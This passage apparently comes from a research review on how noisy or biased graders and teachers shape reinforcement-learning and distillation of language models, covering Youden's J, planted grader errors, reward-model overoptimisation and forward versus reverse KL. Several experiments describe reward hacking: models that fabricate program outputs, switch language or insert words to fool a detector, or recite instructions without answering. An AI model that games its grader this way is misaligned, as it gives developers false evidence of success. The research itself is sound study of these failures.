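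Here η is the learning rate, J is Youden's J and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader gives to the current policy's answers. Because GRPO divides rewards by σ, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ. The update changes the wrong answer's logit by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), and converting this into a change in probability multiplies it by p × (1 − p) again.

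Everything on the right-hand side apart from J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts at random. The equation is a form of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common if its fitness is above the population's average.

The size of J affects only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate" and estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. A noisy grader would then require more computation but would not lower final accuracy.

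The equation also shows that selection is slow when p is close to 0 or 1. With the error rates from the example above, learning is about 370 times slower when the policy is wrong 99% of the time than when it is wrong 70% of the time. If p is exactly 1, it never changes, because there are no right answers to reward. Likewise, a wrong answer with a starting probability of exactly zero never appears, which is the protection that grading is supposed to give. A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice training slows down near these extremes and may or may not get past them.

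When there are several right and several wrong answers, J still determines the direction of change, but the mix within each group changes too. If J is positive, the right answer that was most common at the start displaces the other right answers, while the remaining wrong answers become more evenly distributed.

A KL penalty towards the starting policy pulls the error rate back toward its starting value, so training settles at an intermediate error rate instead of going to 0 or 1. If J is positive, the final error rate is lower than at the start but above 0, and if J is negative, it is higher but short of total collapse. With a negative J, a weak penalty can leave the policy arbitrarily close to collapse, and even a strong one can't make the grader improve the policy.

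Real training may respond to the penalty less than such equations imply. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), researchers changed the reward for two formatting features and trained for 400 steps at three values of β. In theory, halving β should eventually double the effect, but their fitted curve implies an increase of only about 38%. They conjecture that the optimisation process restrains the policy as well as the explicit penalty does. β had almost no effect on how fast the policy moved at first.

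### A test with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python programming, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They graded each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight candidPrograms per problem and no KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

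| Youden's J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether the model improved or got worse in every case. Even a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the model, while one that was slightly worse than chance left it able to solve almost none of the problems. The grader in the second row has the same error rates as the one in the trick example, but its errors are random, and the model gained 5.8 points.

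The evidence for "rate, not fate", the claim that noise slows learning without lowering final accuracy, is weaker. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and the noisier runs were behind. They could have been heading for the same final accuracy as the other runs or for a lower one.

The equation also predicts direction much better than speed. At the starting error rate, it implies that accuracy should initially change about a third as fast with J at −0.1 as with J at 0.3 and only false positives. Yet accuracy changed by 12.6 points in the first case and 1.8 in the second. This may be partly because a deteriorating model writes longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to answers over the length limit, which lowers J further.

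The two settings with J at 0.3 suggest that false positives are worse than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for the end of training, where the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² if there are no false negatives and like 1/t if there are some. But by that result, the grader with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse. The full equation explains the outcome better. Early in training, when most programs are wrong, a grader that never accepts wrong programs rarely gives a reward, so σ is small and the few rewards count for more. Learning therefore starts about 2.3 times as fast as with only false positives. The advantage is smaller with just eight candidates, because most groups contain no accepted program and the model learns nothing from them.

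### Where the assumptions fail

A positive J leads to success only if it stays positive. In the trick example, J starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.03 after the third round and −0.07 after the fourth, which is why accuracy then begins to fall. The grader doesn't change, but it accepts a growing share of the policy's wrong answers. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift, in which case their equation gives only the direction at a particular moment.

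Measurements on fixed sets of answers suggest that such drift could be large. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no access to reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. On the strong model's answers, the grader's J would be negative if it accepted fewer than 83% of right answers. These figures compare different models, not stages of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy finds exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger caused collapse when the grader always accepted it, but the policy did not exploit the same trigger when the grader accepted it half of the time.

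The average J can hide prompts where the grader is misleading. The equation applies to each prompt separately, so if the answer key for a problem is wrong, training favours the wrong answer there even if J is high overall. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that errors cluster within the group of candidates for a prompt, especially when the answers have a complicated form. When errors cluster, drawing more candidates does little to average them out. A preliminary comparison suggests the clustering increases as the policy gets stronger.

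Rad's equation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a version of the replicator equation without this assumption. An answer's growth then depends on the rewards for answers to other prompts, weighted by how strongly updates on those answers affect this one. This growth is still multiplied by the answer's own probability, so a rare answer grows slowly at first, but it can become more likely even if the grader never rewards it.

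In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed how much difference this can make. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four answer choices. Each prompt included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's choice was correct, so the grader made no mistakes. The accuracy of the suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%.

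After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time did not, and neither did models trained without suggestions. Following a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward on average than guessing among four options, and the habit then carried over to prompts where the suggestion was wrong. If each prompt had been learned separately, a perfect grader would have made wrong answers rarer on all of them.

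Soubki and colleagues explain this with the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies an output's probability by ω, and s measures how strongly the output shows some trait, such as agreeing with the suggestion. The average level of the trait then changes by exactly the covariance between ω and s. A trait that tends to occur in rewarded outputs becomes more common even if it has nothing to do with why they were rewarded. Adding up these covariances over training reproduced the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.033 on average. However, the equation accounts for changes only after they happen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

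### Where retraining loops converge

If a policy is retrained repeatedly on outputs chosen by the same grader, it can converge to the outputs that grader scores highest. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for the case where each round fits the distribution of chosen outputs exactly. The probability of every output below the top score shrinks to zero, while the top-scoring outputs keep the proportions they had relative to each other in the starting policy. In the trick example, only the trick would remain. The average of exp(reward) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it stops rising only when all the policy's outputs score the same.

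They tested this on a generator of small images from ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, it produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the generator was producing almost only planes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned, the classes became increasingly unequal, although the reward did not explicitly favour any of them. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

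*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a somewhat inaccurate grader, which it calls a verifier. A linear regression model learns from a small set of real data, generates new data points and refits itself to those the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts a point if it is close enough to what the verifier's own parameters predict. The model receives only the yes-or-no decisions, not those parameters.

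Early rounds can bring the regression estimate closer to the truth. The first estimate is noisy because there is little real data, and filtering removes points that are far off. But Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the verifier's parameters if the number of accepted points per round grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit. If the verifier is only slightly biased, the estimate may therefore improve for a while and then get worse.

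As a simplified example, suppose the true value is 0 and the model's outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's estimate of the value is 1, and it accepts outputs between 0 and 2. The accepted outputs average 0.72, so training moves the centre of the curve to 0.72 without changing its width. The next two rounds move the centre to 0.92 and 0.98, and it eventually settles at 1. The model was centred on the true value at first and acquired the verifier's error, even though the verifier only accepted or rejected the model's own outputs.

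This goes further than reweighting alone could. If the model had reproduced the accepted outputs exactly, all of them would have passed the second round, and the average would have stayed at 0.72. Refitting a bell curve instead raises the probability of values that filtering had removed or that used to be rare, and the next round can select among those. In the long run, the model reaches the same parameters it would have reached by imitating the verifier directly.

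The theorem applies to linear regression, where a single set of parameters can represent both the truth and the verifier's belief. Results from more complex models partly match it. Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the top 10% of its own images for each digit, as scored by a separate verifier network. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or to worse images. A 15-round test on news summaries also showed early gains and then a plateau, but it selected summaries by comparing them with human-written references, so it is weak evidence of how a biased verifier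 would affect a language model.

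## Experiments that plant errors in the grader

Measuring the harm from a flawed grader requires a second, accurate grader that isn't used in training. Real projects rarely have one, because developers who had an accurate grader would train on it. Experimenters therefore treat one grader as correct, build or corrupt another, train on the flawed one, and score the results with the correct one.

### True reward against distance

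Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the design that later experiments followed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges as the true grader. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

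The gold score depended quite predictably on how far the policy had moved. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, a score that peaked at n = 32 would return to its starting value at an n of about 59,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

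With best-of-n, this decline happened entirely among outputs the starting policy could already produce. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same gain or loss. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Its effect was much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

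Larger proxies held up better under optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, although the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues considered both policies too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain,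 but either way, adding data reduces the damage from the grader's errors slowly. The same trend appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

Both studies treat a learned model's preferences as the truth, so they leave out the errors of human judges, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

### Random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and reversed the grader's verdicts on a randomly chosen share of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with accurate rewards and 72.02% with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions. When half the verdicts were reversed, the reward carried no information and training collapsed.

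Another of their experiments makes this tolerance look less impressive. They ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. With accurate verdicts it was less than six points higher, and reversing 40% of the verdicts removed almost four of those points. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before this training and only needed encouragement to do it. The phrase reward eventually backfired, because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space to give an answer.

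The model also had little chance to learn a particular mistake from the reversed verdicts, because it would rarely have seen the same question twice. The reported 150 steps used batches of 128, so they covered at most 19,200 of the 57,000 training questions.

Similar noise did much more harm in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi note that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, even though Youden's J was still 0.4, a level that in theory should only slow learning. They also cite experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed training length in which random reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training set-up, because restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about six points.

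The damage also depends on whether errors affect single candidates or all the candidates for a question. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on all of a question's candidates at once, because they expected that reversing individual verdicts would only slow training. But in programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing whole groups up to 15% of the time lowered them by less than two.

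GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which would explain this. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong. Reversing the verdicts for the whole group gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. If each verdict instead has a separate 10% chance of being reversed, the grader accepts at least one wrong answer 57% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets a score of about +2.6, the same as a lone right answer would get.

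Lv and colleagues also tested learned graders on open-ended questions. Policies trained with 85% and 75% accurate graders did about equally well, with the first ahead by a net 4% of comparisons. The policy trained with a 65% accurate grader was clearly worse, trailing the first by a net 25%. That grader's scores also varied less, so its lower accuracy may not be the only reason.

### Systematic errors on an arithmetic task

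Egashira and colleagues compared the effects of random and systematic errors. The training task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate as many new questions as needed and check every answer exactly, so the researchers could follow the true reward throughout training.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four candidates each. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new questions.

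| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
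| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort these outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed training. But OLMo3-7B with half its right answers rejected was still 13.5 points behind when training ended, so "delay" understates the effect in that case. The label fits the format error better, because the model learned to avoid the marker that triggered rejection, and after that the grader was accurate.

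An extreme version of the format error rejected every answer in English, so at first the grader rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen got around this by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repeated English words that confused the grader's language detector. Accuracy eventually improved, but the false negatives had pushed both models into behaviour that no developer would want.

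When the grader accepted nearly correct numbers, the model's performance plateaued. Within about 50 steps, the grader was accepting almost all of the model's wrong answers, which left the model little to learn from. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to answer too high or too low.

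### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both words guaranteed full marks, but "Certainly" stalled training while "python" ruined it. In both cases, the model's answers changed by more than the added word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model learned to open with that word and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it learned to write a short program and make up the result, since it had no way to run the program. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

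Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage". They use the true grader to score each answer relative to its group, then average the scores of the answers that contain the trigger. For example, if one answer out of four is right, it scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, those two average about +0.6. Conditional advantage is positive when answers containing the trigger tend to be better than the others, and negative when they tend to be worse.

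To test the idea, the researchers sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo3-7B and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained about 60 models, each with a grader that always accepted answers containing a different phrase. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but usually faded if they were rarer. Four of the runs illustrate this pattern.

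| Phrase always accepted | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases were about equally unhelpful, but one was twice as common. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over without answering, while with "let me verify" it learned to answer correctly without using the phrase.

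Egashira and colleagues say such phrases fade because the true reward does not reinforce them. But reweighting alone would not make them fade, because the flawed grader accepted every answer that contained them. If training had only reweighted whole answers, right answers and answers containing the phrase would have kept their starting proportions to each other, and all other answers would have disappeared. Given OLMo's starting accuracy of 16.2%, final accuracy would have been a little under 60% with "reason step by" and about 75% with "let me verify". It was actually 2% with the first phrase and 89% with the second.

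Training therefore did far more damage than reweighting predicts in one case and less in the other, probably because all of a model's answers share the same parameters. Rewarding a phrase from the instructions can teach the model to recite all of them, while learning to solve sums in a clear standard style can make it say "let me verify" less often. How often a phrase appears probably affects which habit spreads first. A phrase that appears in 12.8% of answers would turn up in about 42% of groups of four, compared with 22% for one that appears in 5.9%.

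### Whether effective support protects the policy

These experiments test the claim about graders most directly, and in one case effective support did protect the policy. When training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" trigger had no effect because the model never wrote the word in any of the 128,000 candidates sampled in a full run. Training went much as it did with an accurate grader.

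The same instruction-tuned model was no safer from other errors. When the grader accepted nearly correct numbers, its training collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the base models had only levelled off. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model could already produce near misses easily, so rewarding them did little to improve it. A better starting policy can make a model less likely to produce the outputs that one error rewards and more likely to produce those that another rewards.

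The phrase experiments provide less evidence about very rare behaviour. Even the rarest phrases appeared in about 5% of answers, so a model would produce one several times in every step. The experiments don't show whether a trigger with a frequency of one in 10,000 fades, stays dormant or eventually takes over.

To cause complete collapse, a trigger must also be rewarded reliably. When the grader accepted answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower and did not collapse completely. The Qwen model started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. Errors that depended on answer length were harder to exploit and mostly caused delays.

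The main results held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Occasional use of a true grader

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed grader with the true one on some training steps. When the flawed grader alone led to a plateau, using the true grader on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the true grader on every second step to prevent it.

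The triggers usually remained. The model learned to combine them with correct reasoning, which satisfied both graders. Once every answer contained the trigger, the flawed grader gave them all full marks and so no longer affected training. The model then learned only from the training steps that used the true grader.

This result is encouraging for developers who can make a few careful checks. But how much checking they need depends on whether the error leads to a plateau or a collapse, which they may not know beforehand.

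### Wrong labels the model already believes

A grader that compares answers with a key can also be wrong because the key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys whose wrong entries are the model's own mistakes. They started with a dataset in which Shao and colleagues (2025) had replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had found that training on this key lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 5%.

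Zhu and Kang found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected an equivalent form of the correct answer. They removed these using manual checks, GPT-5 Pro and a second model acting as judge. This cut the dataset by 16.4%, to 12,769 problems.

After training on the cleaned dataset, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average loss across the benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

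These errors lie well within the policy's effective support, because the model itself produced them. The model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong labels than a model trained on the correct ones did, and the variety of its outputs shrank faster. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than it had before training. Rewarding the model's existing mistakes crowded out right answers that it used to find occasionally, even though the grader added no new mistakes to the policy.

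Even so, the model did slightly better than before on a single attempt. This is odd because the grader rejected the right answer and accepted a wrong one on every training question, so J was always negative and the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts collapse on those questions. But the test questions were different, and helpful habits such as formatting the answer properly could carry over to them even if the particular wrong answers did not.

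An answer key filled with random integers did much more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A model would rarely match a random number and so would rarely get a reward, but Zhu and Kang sampled 16 candidates per question, and a single match among 16 scores about +3.9. Occasional large updates towards arbitrary answers may do more harm than steady rewards for plausible mistakes.

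They argue that random reversals like those of Lv and colleagues are unrealistic, because in practice a checker usually gives the same answer the same verdict every time. Gupta and Joshi see less of a conflict between the two studies, because one planted random errors and the other planted errors aligned with the model's own. This seems right, so knowing that a grader has "40% noise" is of little use in predicting the damage unless one also knows what kind of noise it is.

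### The dispute over random rewards

According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because a random reward has a J of zero, so the model should learn nothing from it on average. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

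Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a standard part of PPO and GRPO. Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, during an update. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never can, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. Random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping can leave a net drift towards whatever the model already favours. Here the model favoured a style of reasoning that resembled computer code, which happened to help.

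*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi give the main evidence. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gain from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

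*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes further experiments in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper itself concludes that the clipping effect is too small to act as a signal, that some models from other families also gain, and that the strength of the model is the more important factor. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

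Memorisation seems the best-supported explanation for much of the MATH-500 gain, though clipping may have had a smaller effect. Either way, the random grader added no knowledge. The dispute also weakens the evidence that graders can be very noisy without doing much harm, since Lv and colleagues tested a related Qwen model on the same benchmark. The arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because their questions were new.

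### From planted errors to real graders

An experimenter who plants an error decides what triggers it, how often it gives reward and how common the trigger is at the start of training. Real graders can have many flaws at once, and these interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped using the trigger. The only remaining effect was a delay. OLMo collapsed completely under the same grader.

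The length of the experiment also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that planted eight biases in model judges. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a test that stopped at step 60 would have shown no exploitation. Tests limited to the training task can miss damage as well. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, planted errors in a mathematics grader reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on a science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

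Zhu and Kang used more realistic errors, ones that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The models had 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the damage is not limited to the small models used in most such experiments.

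The range of models is otherwise narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. More fundamentally, planted triggers can show what happens once a policy finds a flaw, but developers can't learn from them how many flaws a real grader has or how likely a policy is to find them.

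## Experiments that plant errors in the teacher

A flawed teacher can either write text for the student to copy or give feedback on text the student has written. Researchers who plant an error in a teacher can compare the two more closely than the grader experiments allow, because they can keep the flaw, prompts and student the same.

### One error, three channels

In Li and colleagues' early-closing experiments, a model receives eight items, such as products that might match a shopping query, and returns a list that gives each item a score. The researchers created the flawed teachers by fine-tuning them on data in which a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item. The error depends on a single decision, whether the model continues or closes the list after item seven.

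Each teacher then trained students by imitation and by two forms of on-policy distillation. With forward KL, the teacher generated a next token at every position in the student's text, and training raised the student's probability for that token. With reverse KL, training raised the probability of the student's own token if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and lowered it otherwise. The on-policy students trained for 42 steps, with 128 prompts per step.

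| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with reverse KL, student's text | Rise with forward KL, student's text | Rise with imitation of teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 points | 13.4 points | 19.8 points |
| Llama 3B from 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B from 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
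| Qwen3.5 4B from 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B from 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

Only reverse KL kept the students from learning the planted error, although they wrote their own text under both losses. The imitation figures are not strictly comparable, because the imitation students trained for 71 steps and had not learned the task beforehand. But imitation still raised the Qwen3 student's error rate by 10.1 points when it used the same starting point, number of steps, batch size and learning rate as the reverse-KL runs.

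Other planted errors gave the same result. One teacher repeated an item's ID in about 20% of its lists. Another wrote database queries that sometimes selected the top two rows instead of the top one, which leaves the query valid but changes its answer. By step 84, forward KL had brought the student to the second teacher's error rate of about 13%. Reverse KL produced no such errors at step 84 or at any later check up to step 210. The result also held when the teacher made errors more often. When a teacher closed 78% of its lists early, forward KL raised the student's rate of early closing by 62.8 points in 42 steps, while reverse KL transmitted none of the error.

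Forward KL on the student's own text also limits what the student can learn from the teacher. One teacher sometimes replaced an item's ID with a fixed, ten-token false ID. After forward-KL training, the student deviated from the real IDs in 12.3% of samples but never wrote the teacher's false ID. The teacher could give feedback on the later tokens of the false ID only after the student had written the earlier ones.

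### Why the student's own probability matters

The difference between the two losses follows from how each one changes the student's logits. At a given position in a response, let p(v) be the student's probability for token v, q(v) the teacher's probability, and z(v) the student's logit. The student computes p(v) as exp(z(v)) divided by the sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u, so raising z(v) by a small amount δ raises log p(v) by δ × (1 − p(v)) and lowers the log-probability of every other token by δ × p(v).

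Forward KL is the sum of q(u) × log(q(u)/p(u)) over all tokens. Only the student's log-probabilities in this sum can change. Raising z(v) changes the sum, per unit of δ, by

−q(v) × (1 − p(v)) + (1 − q(v)) × p(v) = p(v) − q(v).

Training moves in the opposite direction, so it changes the logit in proportion to

q(v) − p(v).

Reverse KL is the sum of p(u) × log(p(u)/q(u)), which we can call R. Here the student's probabilities also serve as the weights, and each weight p(u) changes by p(u) times the change in its logarithm. The terms from the logarithms themselves cancel because the probabilities always add up to one. Raising z(v) then changes R, per unit of δ, by p(v) × (log(p(v)/q(v)) − R), so training changes the logit in proportion to

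p(v) × (log(q(v)/p(v)) + R).

The p(v) at the front is the student's probability, the same p as in the formula from Armandpour and colleagues. Suppose the teacher makes an error 20% of the time, the student makes it once in a million, and there is one alternative token. The forward-KL update is then 0.2, while the reverse-KL update is about 0.000012, or 16,000 times smaller. The logarithm grows as the student's probability shrinks, but far too slowly to compensate. If the student already makes the error 1% of the time, the forward-KL update is only about six times as large as the reverse-KL update, and at 10% the two are nearly equal.

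Scoring only the tokens the student samples gives the same average update. A rare token gets a large correction, but only when the student samples it, which almost never happens.

### Changing the size of one gradient

Researchers can test this explanation by enlarging the update at the decision after item seven during training. If the model doesn't learn the error because that update is small, it should learn the error when the update is larger.

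Li and colleagues first ruled out some simpler explanations. One was that reverse KL made smaller changes to the model. At ten times the usual learning rate, it changed the parameters more per step than forward KL did, yet its error rate after 42 steps was 0.1%, compared with 22.9% for forward KL. Another was that the student never happened to sample the error. But a version of reverse KL that compared the probabilities of all 151,936 tokens at every position, and so did not depend on sampling, produced the error in only 2 of 4,000 lists. The students were also learning from the teacher, mostly which scores to give.

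The researchers then rescaled the gradient at the decision after item seven and left its direction, and the gradient everywhere else, unchanged.

| Training for 42 steps | Qwen3 lists closed early | Llama lists closed early |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, gradient at the decision tripled | 7.2% | not reported |
| Reverse KL, gradient at the decision ten times as large | 17.0% | not reported |
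| Reverse KL, gradient at the decision as large as under forward KL | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL, gradient at the decision as small as under reverse KL | 8.8% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the size of the update at the decision explains the difference between the losses. A loss can also avoid passing on the error only narrowly, since tripling one tiny gradient was enough to pass it on within 42 steps. On Qwen3, shrinking forward KL's gradient at the decision only halved the effect, so its updates at other positions must have contributed too.

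The equation is much less reliable at predicting speed. It predicts that reverse KL would raise the Qwen3 student's error rate by 1.7 points at the usual learning rate and 9.3 points at ten times that rate, but the measured rises were 0 and 0.1. It also predicts that no student would adopt the error within 210 steps, but three of eight did. Across more than 1,400 individual contexts, the change at the decision did not depend on how likely the error had initially been there. The equation leaves out the effect of shared parameters.

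### When reverse KL passes the error on

Longer training shows how uncertain the delay is. In the 210-step runs with Qwen3, each student either rose to about the teacher's error rate or stayed at no more than one error in 800 lists. When the teacher compared probabilities for the whole vocabulary, all five students adopted the error. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students adopted it fully. Li and colleagues have no explanation for the difference between model families, so a developer could not have predicted Qwen3's behavior from the Llama runs.

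Students that already make the error get little protection. One Qwen3 student's error rate rose from 1.3% to about 21% in 42 steps, slightly above the teacher's rate. The threshold for the starting error rate was at most 0.11% for this pair of models and between 0.09% and 0.33% for another. A developer would need thousands of samples to tell whether a student was above it.

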